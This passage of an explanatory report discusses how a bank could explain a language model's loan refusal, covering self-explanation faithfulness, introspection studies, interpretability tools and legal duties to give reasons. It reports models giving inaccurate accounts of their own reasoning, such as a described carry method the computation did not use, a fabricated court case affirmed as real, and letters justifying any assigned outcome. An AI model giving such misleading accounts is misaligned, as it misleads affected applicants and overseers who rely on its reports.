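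The explanations helped least on such dilemmas, where they improved predictions by an average of only 6% of the possible gain and made them worse for some models. In the income task, by contrast, changing a person's sex or race did not make misleading explanations more common. This is consistent with the loan experiment, because an influence that changes 3 decisions in 100 barely affects a measure of overall prediction, even though the law may forbid that influence.

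Explanations by other models helped almost as much as self-explanations. Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the normalised gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7%, and for Gemma 3 from 35.0% to 33.2%. The consistent advantage of self-explanations suggests that models draw on some information about themselves that other models lack. However, a model that had seen only the case and the answer provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit.

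In the Qwen 3 family, explanations written for the user also led to better predictions than the chains of thought did, perhaps because the chains were about five times as long. The main criteria are easier to find in a short explanation. Chains of thought do better with planted hints because a long chain is more likely to mention a stray influence somewhere.

Because faithfulness is so hard to measure, Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers also to judge self-explanations by their actionability, meaning whether they help people make decisions and take action. For example, a letter that prompted Brandt to check her credit-card record would be useful even if nobody knew whether it was faithful. They describe actionability as a complement to faithfulness that can't replace it. They suggest having the language model put the results of a more reliable method into plain words, or write arguments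 for and against a decision that a human then makes. They consider self-explanations insufficient by themselves for important decisions made without a human.

### Sarkar's argument

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, rejects the idea more fundamentally. He points out that a model asked to explain an output runs again and predicts more tokens. A real explanation of the mechanism would have to draw on the training data, parameters or activations that produced the first output. If the model can't access that information while it writes, the explanation can't reflect it. He thinks the same is true if the user asks for the answer and the explanation together. The Dutch data protection authority cites his argument in its draft guidance, which does not accept self-explanations.

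Sarkar calls the texts a model produces when asked to explain itself "exoplanations", because they come from outside the process they are supposed to describe. In his example, two New York lawyers submitted a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and ChatGPT said that it was and that he could find it in legal databases. Sarkar still thinks such texts can be useful, and he would let a model offer arguments for and against its answer, provided it first stated that it couldn't explain its own behaviour.

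The argument depends on whether its "if" condition holds. A model can't look up its parameters or training data while writing a letter. But when a transformer writes the letter in the same conversation as the decision, its attention heads can use vectors computed at earlier positions, including the position where it produced "refuse". Some information about the first computation is available this way, although the model may not use it. If the bank starts a new conversation with a different instruction, the model computes different activations and can't use the original ones.

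Sarkar's standard for a real explanation is also looser than it seems, because he counts LIME as one, and LIME only measures how a model responds to altered files. A model writes a self-explanation without any such measurements. But if the bank then runs altered files through the model and the results match the letter, the letter has much the same support as a LIME score.

### Reports of internal states

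Experiments on introspection test whether models can use information about their own activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) changed a Claude model's activations himself, so that he knew what a correct report would be. He recorded the model's activations for a text in capital letters and subtracted those for a control text, which left a vector representing "all caps". He then added this vector to the model's activations while asking whether it noticed an injected thought.

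In one run, Claude Opus 4.1 answered that it detected an injected thought, which it connected with loudness or shouting. It reported the injection before it could have inferred it from its own words. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept about 20% of the time. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable" and warns that the models may invent other details in their answers. He also notes that models can misdescribe how they do arithmetic.

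In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the unrelated word "bread" into the model's side of a conversation and asked the model about it. The model answered that the word was an accident. But if he had also added a vector for "bread" to the activations before that word, the model tended to accept the word as intentional. Its answer therefore depended on earlier activations as well as the visible text, which Sarkar's argument assumes is impossible.

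Other researchers have reported much higher success rates. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reported up to 84.0% accuracy in detecting earlier injections when suitable prompts were used. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered the activations for one of nine sentences and asked the OLMo 3 32B model to identify the sentence. The model was right 89.6% of the time when they made a strong change at the first layer, but 37.7% of the time when they made a change of the same relative strength a few layers later. Guessing would be right 11% of the time.

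The model could have reached the higher figure without any general ability to inspect its own computation, because the change left an obvious trace. A simple classifier that Rubin and colleagues trained on the model's activations found the sentence 99.1% of the time. Even in an untrained network with random parameters, it succeeded 37.2% of the time.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) raise a similar doubt about detection. They added trials that pushed the model towards a concept only through the wording of the prompt, without editing its activations. Four models frequently classified these trials as injections. They conclude that the models were reacting to something unusual, not specifically to a change in their activations. They also re-examined experiments in which models had to predict labels derived from their own activations, and found that simple classifiers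 given only the input could do as well.

The most relevant experiment for a loan decision is in *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and Morris, 2025). They trained language models to make decisions using particular weights for different attributes, then asked the models what weights they used. The answers were accurate, and further training made them more accurate, an improvement that carried over to other complex decisions. A bank might one day train its model to describe its lending criteria this way. But according to Singh and colleagues, the reports may come from stored knowledge of the model's general preferences, without any monitoring of the decision itself. Such reports might be enough to describe how the bank treats applicants in general, but Brandt needs to know what happened in her case.

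The wider evidence is divided. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) claims that leading models have privileged access to how they decide, but finds that good performance on one task doesn't easily transfer to others. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the results "mixed", partly because a model's judgements about grammar matched its own probabilities no better than other models' judgements matched them.

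Sarkar's title is therefore too strong as a general claim. Models can sometimes report a fact about their activations, and their explanations help predict their decisions. But nobody has shown that a model can reliably identify which facts in a long file led to its decision, so the Dutch authority has good reason not to accept a self-explanation without other evidence.

### Checking one letter

Suppose Brandt's bank asks its model for a letter and gets this: "We refused your application mainly because you missed a credit-card payment last year. Your short time in your present job also counted against you. Your religion played no part." Self-explanations improve predictions on average, but that is not a good reason to trust this letter. It might be one of the misleading ones, and no one could tell from its wording.

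The bank can check each sentence separately by turning it into a prediction. Its earlier reruns support the first two sentences. A clean record would have got her the loan, and six years in the job would have made a refusal less likely without changing the outcome.

To test the third sentence, the bank has to delete the reference to her religious community and nothing else. If the probability falls from 0.69 to 0.65, while harmless edits of the same length move it by no more than 0.01, the sentence is false. The bank would still have refused Brandt without the reference to religion, but an applicant at 0.52 could lose a loan because of the same shift. The bank would miss this effect if it compared only the outcomes and not the probabilities.

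If the letter had not mentioned religion, there would have been no sentence to check, so the bank also needs a list of factors that it may not use. It should change each factor in Brandt's file, including indirect signs of it such as a first name or club membership, and repeat the test on many other files. A shift too small to distinguish from noise in one file may be clear across 2,500 files. The test still covers only the factors on the list.

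As a further check, the bank can give the model Brandt's file, tell it falsely that her loan was approved, and ask for reasons. If it writes an equally confident letter about her steady income and savings, the bank has learned that the model will justify whichever result it is given. The original letter may still be correct, but its fluency is not evidence that it is.

If the model reasons before it decides, the bank can also swap the chains of thought between two versions of the file, as in the example about religion. This shows whether a fact influenced the decision through the reasoning or directly.

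Most of these checks require the reruns the bank had hoped to avoid, although the bank can use the model's letter to choose which ones to do first. The bank should then send Brandt only the sentences the reruns support. If the check on religion fails, deleting the third sentence isn't enough, because the bank would still be using her religion to decide.

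## Tracing the computation inside the model

Deleting the reference to Brandt's religious community can show the bank whether that reference mattered, but not how. The bank also has to know which words to delete.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for such influences in the model's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys their methods and examines whether understanding how models work makes them safer. Brandt needs only evidence of why the model refused her, and the methods differ a lot in what they can prove about that.

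### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that an analyst trains on a model's activations. To find out whether the bank's model represents religion, she could write 2,000 loan files, mention a religious community in half of them, and run the model on them all. From each run she saves one vector of activations, h, such as the one at the last position after block 20. She then trains a formula like

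probability that the file mentions religion = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · h + b)))

to reproduce her labels. Training adjusts only the vector w and the number b, and leaves the bank's model as it is. When she puts in the activations from a new file, the probe returns a probability. If it is right about 95% of the files it hasn't seen before, the activations contain information about religion.

A probe shows only a correlation, because the model may represent an applicant's religion without using it in the decision. In the introspection experiments on OLMo 3, a classifier beat chance even on an untrained network. Barez and colleagues write that the many probing studies from 2016 to 2019 produced a rich catalogue of what activations contain, but that researchers still have to consider carefully what they can conclude from the presence of information.

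A negative result is also weak evidence. If both very high and very low values of a unit meant that an applicant was religious, a probe that only adds up weighted values would miss it.

### Activation patching

Activation patching can show a cause because it changes the activations in the middle of a run. It needs two texts, in this case two versions of Brandt's file. The bank runs its model on the version with a clean credit-card record, where the lead for "refuse" is −0.4, and saves the activations. It then runs the model on her actual file, where the lead is 0.8, but replaces one vector with the corresponding vector from the clean file. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

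Say the bank does this at the last position after block 20, and the lead comes out at −0.1. The patch has closed

(0.8 − (−0.1)) / (0.8 − (−0.4)) = 0.9 / 1.2 = 75%

of the gap between the two files. If the same patch after block 5 leaves the lead at 0.8, most of the information about the payment must have reached the last position somewhere between those blocks.

Some large effects are trivial. Patching the last position after the final block always closes the whole gap, because the model only has to convert that vector into scores. The two files also have to line up token by token, or the bank will put the vector for "savings" where the vector for "payment" should be. As with SHAP, the result depends on which file is used for comparison.

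Patching can miss a cause when there is a second one. For the applicant who also had a court debt, even a patch that removed every trace of the missed payment would hardly lower the probability of "refuse".

### Sparse autoencoders

Someone has to suspect a particular factor before they can train a probe or choose a patch. A sparse autoencoder is supposed to find the features in a model's activations without that guess.

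It is a separate network, which researchers train on a very large number of activation vectors from the model. One half turns each vector x into a much longer list of feature values, none of them negative. The other half multiplies each value by a learned direction and adds up the results to get a copy of the vector, x̂. In a common version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the feature values)

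Minimizing the squared distance keeps the copy close to the original, and minimizing the sum pushes most feature values to zero. A person or another language model then reads the texts on which a feature is most active and labels the feature, for example "missed payment". The label is based on a correlation between the feature's activity and the content of those texts, so to find out whether the feature affects decisions, someone has to change its value during a run and see what happens to the output.

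In the invented model with two units, a missed payment adds 2 to unit A and 1 to unit B, and short employment adds 1 to each, so Brandt's file produces the activations (3, 2). An ideal autoencoder would learn the directions (2, 1) and (1, 1) and find each once in her file, which an expert reading the parameters couldn't do.

But the autoencoder might also learn (3, 2) as a separate direction meaning "missed payment in a new job". Her file would then need one active feature instead of two, and the autoencoder is trained to keep that number low. The "missed payment" feature would stay at zero, and an analyst who looked it up might conclude that the model had ignored the payment. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) call a closely related problem feature absorption. Their example is a feature for American cities except New York and Los Angeles, which have their own, more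 specific features.

Features can also be much narrower than their labels. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during". Many features seemed to mean "say 'during'", but none of them was active on all twelve prompts. Barez and colleagues list further faults of autoencoders, including duplicate features and features that change with the random seed. Two analysts could therefore train autoencoders on the same activations and get different features for Brandt's file.

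In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared ways to detect harmful intent in users' requests. On unfamiliar kinds of requests, classifiers built on autoencoder features did worse than simple probes on the original activations, and the team gave autoencoders lower priority. An auditor who already knows she is looking for religion or sex should therefore probably start with a probe.

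### Attribution graphs

A list of features doesn't show how one feature leads to another. Researchers at Anthropic tried to map those connections for single prompts in two companion papers. Ameisen and colleagues describe the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The first step is to train a replacement for the model's feed-forward layers. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts what a feed-forward layer will add to the running vector instead of reconstructing its input. The largest replacement for Haiku has 30 million features, of which an average of 235 are active per token.

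For each prompt, the researchers add an "error node" wherever the replacement's output differs from the original model's, and they hold the attention weights at their values from the original run. The replacement then gives exactly the same output as the model on that prompt. This match is not evidence that anyone understands the computation, because the error nodes are defined to make up any difference.

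A computer then calculates how much each active feature contributes to each later one:

contribution = activation of the earlier feature × weight between the two

If a feature for missed payments has an activation of 2 and the weight to a "high risk" feature is 0.6, the contribution is 1.2. These contributions form a graph that runs from the tokens of the prompt to the output, with up to millions of connections even for a short prompt. The program keeps roughly the most influential tenth of the nodes, which loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. People then label the features, combine similar ones into groups, and draw a simplified diagram.

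Since the graph describes the replacement model, it only suggests causes in the real one. To test a suggestion, the researchers change the corresponding features in the real model. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

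### How the model adds 36 and 59

In the best-known of these traces, the model has to add 36 and 59. It answers 95. When the researchers asked how it had got there, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, as children learn to do at school. The graph contained something else:

| | The model's account | The traced computation |
|---|---|---|
| Last digit | 6 + 9 = 15, so write 5 and carry 1 | One number ends in 6 and the other in 9, so the sum ends in 5 |
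| Size | 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 tens | A number near 36 plus a number near 60 is about 92 |
| Result | 95 | The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95 |

The two paths run in parallel and join near the end. Lindsey and colleagues found the same features when they traced the answer in the longer conversation that included the question about the method.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the paths by reversing the sign of selected features. Suppressing the feature for "ends in 6" disrupted the path for the last digit but left the path for the rough size mostly intact, and the model answered 98. That looks like the old tens digit followed by the last digit of 9 + 9 = 18. By the same pattern, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, from 6 + 6 = 12, but the model answered 91. The researchers warn against reading too much into such numbers.

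These tests are good evidence that the model used the two paths. It is harder to establish that the model didn't carry a 1, because the graph might be missing a step. But the path for the size still worked when the researchers disrupted the path for the last digit. In school addition, the tens digit depends on the ones digit, so this result is evidence against carrying.

The model describes a valid method that gives the right answer, so checking the arithmetic could not have revealed that the model had used a different one. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the model learned to add and to explain addition through different processes, and its explanations imitate those in its training data. Letters explaining loan refusals might well have the same fault, though a loan decision is far harder to trace than a sum.

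### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published examples from that quarter, and even those capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The replacement's error for Haiku was 21.7%, relative to the size of what it should reproduce. A small part of the activations can decide a close case, so this doesn't mean that the graphs explain 78.3% of a decision. Ameisen and colleagues also ran a replacement for a smaller model without correcting its errors. It chose the same next token as the original model in about half of the test cases, which excluded the easiest predictions. In one example graph from that model, they could trace 61% of the influence on the output back to the prompt. The rest came from error nodes, which have no explanation.

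When the method works, a trained person can spot the main mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one to two hours. Checking that picture takes longer. If 1,000 refused applicants asked for a trace and each trace took 1.5 hours, the bank would need 1,500 hours of expert work to give about 250 of them a satisfying account. A trace of Brandt's file would probably be less likely than average to succeed, because the graphs grow with the length of the text and most of the successful examples are only a sentence or two long.

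The method also handles the kind of question her bank asks badly. The researchers asked Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, and it correctly chose B. The graph traced the answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(B)", but didn't show how the model had recognised 1945 as correct, because that step was in the attention weights, which the method copies without explaining. A model choosing between "approve" and "refuse" may well rely on attention in a similar way, and the graph might then show little more than that both words appeared in the instruction.

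The graphs also include only active features, but a decision sometimes depends on a feature that stayed at zero. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and other features suppress them when a familiar name appears. To explain why Haiku invents an answer, one has to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive. A bank's refusal could similarly result from something missing from the applicant's file, such as a long history with the bank.

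### More than one explanation can fit

More than one trace of a model's computation may pass the same tests. A bank might flag a joint application if exactly one of the two partners has signed it. One program could check that at least one partner signed and that they didn't both sign. Another could check whether only the first partner signed or only the second did. Both programs flag the same applications, but an explanation of how one works would be false of the other.

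In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined whether testing a network's internal workings can settle such questions. They trained small networks on simple logical functions so that they could list every candidate explanation. They looked for circuits, which are parts of a network that together produce a behaviour. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and one circuit could have several interpretations. Interventions didn't remove the ambiguity, because more than one algorithm could match the network's causal structure.

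These networks were tiny and weren't transformers. A big model might leave less room for rival explanations, but that seems unlikely, and nobody could list all the possible explanations to check. So Brandt's expert and the bank's could each produce a circuit that passes the usual tests and still disagree about why the model refused her.

A circuit that is correct for one loan file may also be wrong for the next. Researchers usually look for one circuit per task, which assumes that the model handles every example the same way. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that circuits from different variants of the same task can overlap very little, and that a circuit from one variant can reproduce the model's behaviour poorly on another's examples. A supervisor who traces the model's decisions on ten loan files therefore can't assume that it handled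 the other thousand the same way.

The labels can also be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues checked their labels for addition features by running all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotting when each feature was active. They found many mistakes in the labels, which they had based on examples of text. One feature they had labeled "the sum ends in 5" actually stood for "6 plus 9". Labels in a loan model can't be checked this way, because nobody can list every possible loan file. A feature labeled "religion" might really respond to voluntary work, and a graph with that label could lead someone to wrongly accuse the bank of using an applicant's religion.

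### Reading words from the activations

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, Anthropic, July 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, which turns the vector at any position and layer into a ranked list of words without a separate dictionary of features.

To build the lens for a layer, the researchers measure how a slight change in the vector there would change the final vectors at the same position and all later ones. They average this over 1,000 texts, which gives a matrix J. For a new vector h, the lens then calculates

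word scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

where norm rescales the vector and W is the matrix that the model itself uses to score the next token. The words at the top are those that the vector would, on average, make the model more likely to write at some point, even if it never writes them in this case.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read code with a bug or search results with a hidden malicious instruction, the lens returned words for these problems. In some safety tests, the lens returned "fake" and "fictional", and removing the corresponding representations could make the model behave harmfully when it otherwise had not. The effect of this intervention is evidence of a cause, while the words alone only suggest what to investigate.

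An auditor could apply the lens to Brandt's file. If "church" ranked high just before the decision, she would have a reason to remove that component and run the model again. If it didn't appear, she would have learned much less. The lens can only show single tokens, its results are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and Gurnee and colleagues find that most of the model's features lie outside the part it can read. The model can still do a great deal of automatic processing with that part suppressed, and a small prejudice about applicants seems like something that could work automatically.

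Published traces of decisions about people are still limited. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Haiku chose a follow-up question about a patient, but they picked a simple case with textbook symptoms. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) proposes a "Causal Auditor" for hiring, which would let a reviewer select a sentence from the model's justification, such as one about limited leadership potential, and see which lines of the CV and internal features led to it. The paper suggests extending the idea to credit and benefits, but calls the application speculative.

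### Finding and altering race and gender

Researchers have got further with the simpler task of finding one protected attribute in a model's activations and neutralising it. Karvonen and Marks (2025) did this in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* with models that decided whom to invite to a job interview.

Karvonen and Marks gave the models CVs that differed only in signs of race or gender, such as the name, and told them not to discriminate. With short, simple prompts, the models treated the groups almost equally. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or a demand to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black over white candidates and women over men. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

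Karvonen and Marks then altered the activations of four models with downloadable weights. For gender, the procedure in each layer is as follows:

1. Run the model on invented texts about men and women, and average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each entry by how much it normally varies, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction, u.
3. Measure how far each group's average lies along u, and take the midpoint, b.
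4. During a real decision, replace every activation vector v with v − (v · u − b) u.

If the average position along u is 3 for women and 1 for men, the midpoint is 2. A vector from Brandt's file at 2.8 moves to 2, and everything at right angles to u stays the same. The position along u then no longer indicates whether the applicant is a man or a woman.

The edit reduced the differences in interview rates to less than 2.5 points in every case, and usually to less than 1. It also worked when the CVs named no race but mentioned an alumni group at either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or at Georgetown or Emory. Karvonen and Marks had calculated the race direction from quite different texts, so this is good evidence that the models were inferring race from the college, which a rerun with a different first name would not have revealed.

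The intervention lowered two of the models' scores on a general knowledge test by less than half a point, but one of the others lost 3.7 points. Deleting the directions without also moving the values to the midpoint severely damaged the Gemma-3 models.

This experiment was on groups, covered only two races and two genders, and used no detailed job descriptions. An earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan, which Karvonen and Marks summarise, only halved the bias in two smaller models and worked poorly when the prompt was reworded. But the edit could also test a single decision. The bank would run Brandt's file with and without it. If the probability of "refuse" fell from 0.69 to 0.64 with the edit, while edits of the same size in random directions moved it by no more than 0.01, something along the gender direction had counted against her.

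The direction might not represent gender alone. If women in the invented texts worked part-time more often than men, it would partly represent part-time work. Karvonen and Marks raise a similar concern about the colleges, which differ in prestige and region as well as racial makeup.

### Proving that a factor played no part

The bank's draft letter to Brandt included the sentence "Your religion played no part." None of these methods can prove it. A probe might fail to find religion because the model represents it in a way that a simple formula can't detect. If neutralising a religion direction leaves the probability at 0.69, the model might still get the same information from another direction. A graph without a religion feature might still contain religion in an error node, in the attention weights, or in a mislabelled feature.

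Lindsey and colleagues write that there is a very significant likelihood that their method would miss a computation that matters for safety. Finding no problem in a model would be only a "very modest" reason to think it less dangerous. They are concerned with deception and hidden goals, but the argument applies equally to a bias that moves a loan decision by a few hundredths.

The ordinary rerun is a better test than the internal edit of whether the sentence about religion mattered. If deleting it leaves the probability unchanged, that sentence had no net effect on her result. The rerun covers every path from the sentence to the output, including any that pass through error nodes. The internal edit can still help, since it may catch indirect signs of her religion that nobody thought to delete. A bank that did both on many files could say that it had looked for an influence of religion in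 two different ways and found none above a stated size, which is a weaker claim than "played no part" but could be true.

### Who could use a trace

An attribution graph has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections even after the program has removed the least important ones. If the Court of Justice doesn't accept a complex formula as an explanation for a layperson, it would be unlikely to accept this graph. A simplified diagram would be easier for Brandt to read, but the bank that drew it would choose what to leave out. Lindsey and colleagues describe these diagrams as subjective simplifications that lose even more information.

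*Making Sense of the Unsensible* (Herrera, 2025), a survey of explanations for language models, separates technical explanations for developers and auditors from explanations for the people a decision affects. Traces are technical explanations. A supervisory authority could use them to identify factors to test, or a court's expert could use an intervention to check a reason the bank gave.

They would also need access to the model's activations. A bank that rents its model over the internet usually can't see or change these, so only the developer could do the work. But the result of an intervention can be much simpler than the method. If the developer neutralised the gender direction and the model then approved Brandt's loan, she would know what to ask the bank without seeing a graph.

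## Arranging the decision so that adequate reasons can be given

A human loan officer couldn't give Brandt a trace of the computation in her brain, and no law requires one. If the officer refused the loan, she would write that Brandt had missed a payment, and most people would accept that as her reason. So the bank may fairly ask why it must know more about its model than about its staff.

### Whether people are less opaque

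In the July 2025 guide with the hypothetical mortgage letter, Debevoise distinguishes five things that a company might explain about a decision:

- the process, including what the model did and what people did;
- the design of the model, such as its purpose and main features;
- the data used to train and run it;
- the rationale, meaning the factors that weighed most;
- the model itself, meaning the mechanism that combined those factors.

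People can't supply the last of these for their own decisions either. A loan officer doesn't know exactly how much her view of the economy affected a refusal, or why she doubted that the income from an applicant's second job would last. American credit law requires a lender to give the rationale for its decision but not the mechanism that produced it. Debevoise concludes that most decisions by generative AI can already be explained about as well as we expect human decisions to be.

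The argument assumes the bank can find out the rationale. Debevoise imagines a CV-scoring tool that can identify the two factors that weighed most, but warns that a language model's explanation of its own output will almost certainly be inaccurate. The bank would have to find those two factors some other way, for instance by rerunning the file.

Slosser and Olsen defend a more philosophical version in *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability* (Internet Policy Review, 2025). Their "universal inscrutability argument" is that nobody knows in mechanistic detail how brains or language models reach decisions, so the existing legal duty to give reasons is enough for both.

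Sarid and Ben-Zvi argued in 2023 that administrative law is about motivating reasons, meaning factors that support a decision and that the official actually considered. In their view, people are not black boxes, because we can ask them for their reasons and examine the answers. Slosser and Olsen reply that an official's private motives may have nothing to do with what justifies the decision in law, and that the reasons that count are the institution's. They argue that if a machine can produce reasons as good as a person's, it doesn't matter that it has no motives. They suggest checking whether its reasons are that good with something like a Turing test, which tests whether a machine can pass for a person.

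This works well when a rule settles the case. If the limit for a roof is 9 metres and the plan shows 11, anyone with the plan and the rule can check that the refusal is right, whether a person or a machine drafted it. Loans are different, because more than one reason could justify refusing Brandt. Lawyers judging the payment letter and the job letter in a Turing test might give both full marks, although only the payment letter is true. Slosser and Olsen's test wouldn't guard against persuasive but false explanations, although they want institutions robust enough to do so.

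People, unlike models, can also be held responsible. *Lost in Translation* (Wasserman Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren, 2023) argues that the duty to give reasons developed for human decision-makers and works partly through social pressure. An officer who knows that she will have to defend a refusal to Brandt, her manager or a judge has a reason to read the file carefully. A model doesn't consider the consequences of its predictions. The people who chose the model and set the threshold can feel that pressure, but they never read Brandt's file.

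But a model is much easier to test than an officer. The bank can run 50 versions of Brandt's file without one run affecting the next, whereas an officer would recognise the file the second time. In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) expected explanation to be easier for AI systems than for people in some ways and harder in others. They concluded that AI systems should generally be able to give the kinds of explanation the law requires of people, though sometimes at considerable cost.

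### Which duties the comparison affects

The comparison helps the bank most with its duty under Article 86 of the AI Act, which requires an account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. An officer could give an equivalent account of her own decision without knowing anything about neurons.

Regulation B's official interpretations set matching rules for the reasons a lender gives, whether a person or a scoring system made the decision. If a person made it, the reasons must be based on factors in the applicant's record that the person actually reviewed. In either case, the lender cannot replace the real reason with a better-sounding one.

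For German authorities, the comparison works for decisions that follow strictly from a rule. Under section 39 of the Administrative Procedure Act, the reasons for a discretionary decision should also show the considerations the authority started from. A well-argued draft doesn't show these if nobody at the authority considered anything.

The comparison is weakest under the GDPR, which deliberately treats automated decisions differently. *How should AI decisions be explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024), a review of European law, finds no general duty to treat human and machine decisions equally. The Court of Justice requires an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied", so the bank can't defend a false account of its model by pointing out that officers also deceive themselves. The bank can still object to a demand for every step of the computation, which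 the Court doesn't want either.

If Brandt's sex counted against her, a respectable reason in the letter is no defence for the bank under equality law, whether an officer or a transformer made the decision.

### The transformer decides and another tool explains

A bank that hasn't built its system yet can choose a design that makes its duties easier to meet. Loredan (2026) argues in *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design* that it must do so, because Article 25 of the GDPR obliges controllers to build data protection into their systems. The Dutch authority's advice to check explainability before deployment has the same practical effect.

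Brandt's bank already uses the simplest design, in which the transformer makes the decision and a separate procedure, the reruns, supplies the reasons. The bank can truthfully tell her what it changed in her file and how those changes affected the decision. It can't give her the principle behind the refusal, because it has only seen the model's decisions on some files.

This design also lets the bank choose an explanation that looks informative but isn't. An article in the National Law Review describes a hypothetical letter that attributes a refusal 40% to the credit score, 30% to the income ratio and the rest to other factors. According to the article, such a letter can satisfy the rules while revealing little about how the system decided. Brandt's SHAP scores, as percentages, would be 65% for the payment and 35% for the job with one comparison file and 14% and 86% with the other, and a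 letter giving either pair would look equally exact.

Legal scholars are mostly sceptical of such tools. Fresz and Dubovitskaya's review, *How should AI decisions be explained?*, derives requirements for explanations from data protection, product liability, the duties of company managers and other areas of law. It concludes that each area needs explanations with different properties and that current methods don't fully provide them. The methods are weakest at giving correct explanations and at estimating how far each one can be relied on. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), legal experts assessed explanations of an automated credit decision. Their views were mixed, and the study could not establish that any method complied with the GDPR.

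Górski (2026) goes further in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* and calls purely technical explanations a "regulatory fiction", because a company can comply on paper while the customer learns nothing she can use. He describes research in which lawyers received passages of text with the most influential fragments marked. The lawyers, who are used to facts, evidence and chains of argument, didn't know how to interpret the markings.

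Górski wants companies to give a justification instead. It would set out the facts of the case and the relevant law and contract terms, then connect them in an argument that the customer and a supervisor can follow. He compares the bank with a judge, whom nobody expects to explain a ruling with a record of firing neurons. In *A mapping of technical and legal desiderata of explanations*, Bringas Colmenarejo, State and Comandé similarly read European law as requiring both explainability and "justificability".

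Wasserman Rozen and colleagues are more pessimistic. They find that explanation tools don't improve the decision and do little to help the person contest it, but are extremely good at making people trust the system. They warn that companies could misuse this and urge regulators to reconsider relying on such explanations.

These two positions conflict more than they seem to. Górski suggests that a language model could write the justification from the case data and the output of explanation tools, though he worries that it might invent facts. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues fear exactly this kind of fluent letter. If the bank asked the model for the best justification of Brandt's refusal, it might well get the job letter. The kind of letter Górski suggests is easier to use than a list of scores, but the bank would have to limit it to reasons that the reruns support.

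The sceptics are right about raw scores, but a statement based on a technical test may still satisfy the law, since the Court of Justice itself gave a counterfactual as an example. The law doesn't require a perfect technical reconstruction. Górski reports that European courts have generally not required companies to provide enough information for a person to recalculate a score. Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 2* (2024) argues that an algorithm's complexity doesn't automatically rule out a meaningful explanation. Debevoise makes the same point with an illness. "I was run down and caught a virus at a party" leaves out nearly everything that happened in the immune system, but a doctor can use it. The statement has to be true, though. If the patient had actually become ill from bad oysters, the story about the party would mislead the doctor.

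### The transformer reads and a published rule decides

Suppose the bank tries to summarise its model as a points table. It starts at −1.3, adds 1.4 for a missed payment and 0.8 for short employment, and compares the totals with the transformer's leads for "refuse":

| Unfavourable facts in the file | Transformer | Points table |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment and short employment | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Missed payment alone | 0.2 | 0.1 |
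| Short employment alone | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| Neither | −1.4 | −1.3 |

Every total is off by 0.1. No table with one row per fact can get all four errors below that, because the two facts together change the transformer's output by less than the sum of their separate effects. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) states the general principle that an explanation of any model needs a minimum complexity to stay within a given error. A legal requirement for a simpler explanation within that error cannot be met. Here, that would include a requirement for at most two rows and an error below 0.1.

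The points table still gives the same four decisions as the transformer. If the bank used the table to decide, the error would disappear, because the table would then be the procedure the bank applied. The limit concerns explanations of a model the bank has already chosen, and the bank is free to choose another.

It could therefore use the transformer only to read. The model finds the relevant facts in Brandt's page of text, and a few lines of ordinary software apply a rule that the bank has published:

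- a payment missed in the last year: 14 points;
- less than a year in the present job: 8 points;
- more than 13 points in total: refuse.

Brandt gets 22 points. She can see that the missed payment was enough by itself for a refusal and that her short employment wasn't. The bank doesn't need SHAP, a second language model or a trace to tell her this. It should also let the software that applies the rule compile the list of reasons, because the language models in Arunkumar's tests often left out reasons even when they had the exact rules.

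How the model extracts facts from the text remains opaque. It might overlook the "never" in "has never missed a payment" and wrongly give the applicant 14 points for a missed payment. If the model extracts each fact correctly 98% of the time and a form has 20 of them, the chance of no mistakes is 0.98^20, or about 67%, assuming that mistakes are independent. About one applicant in three would have at least one wrong entry.

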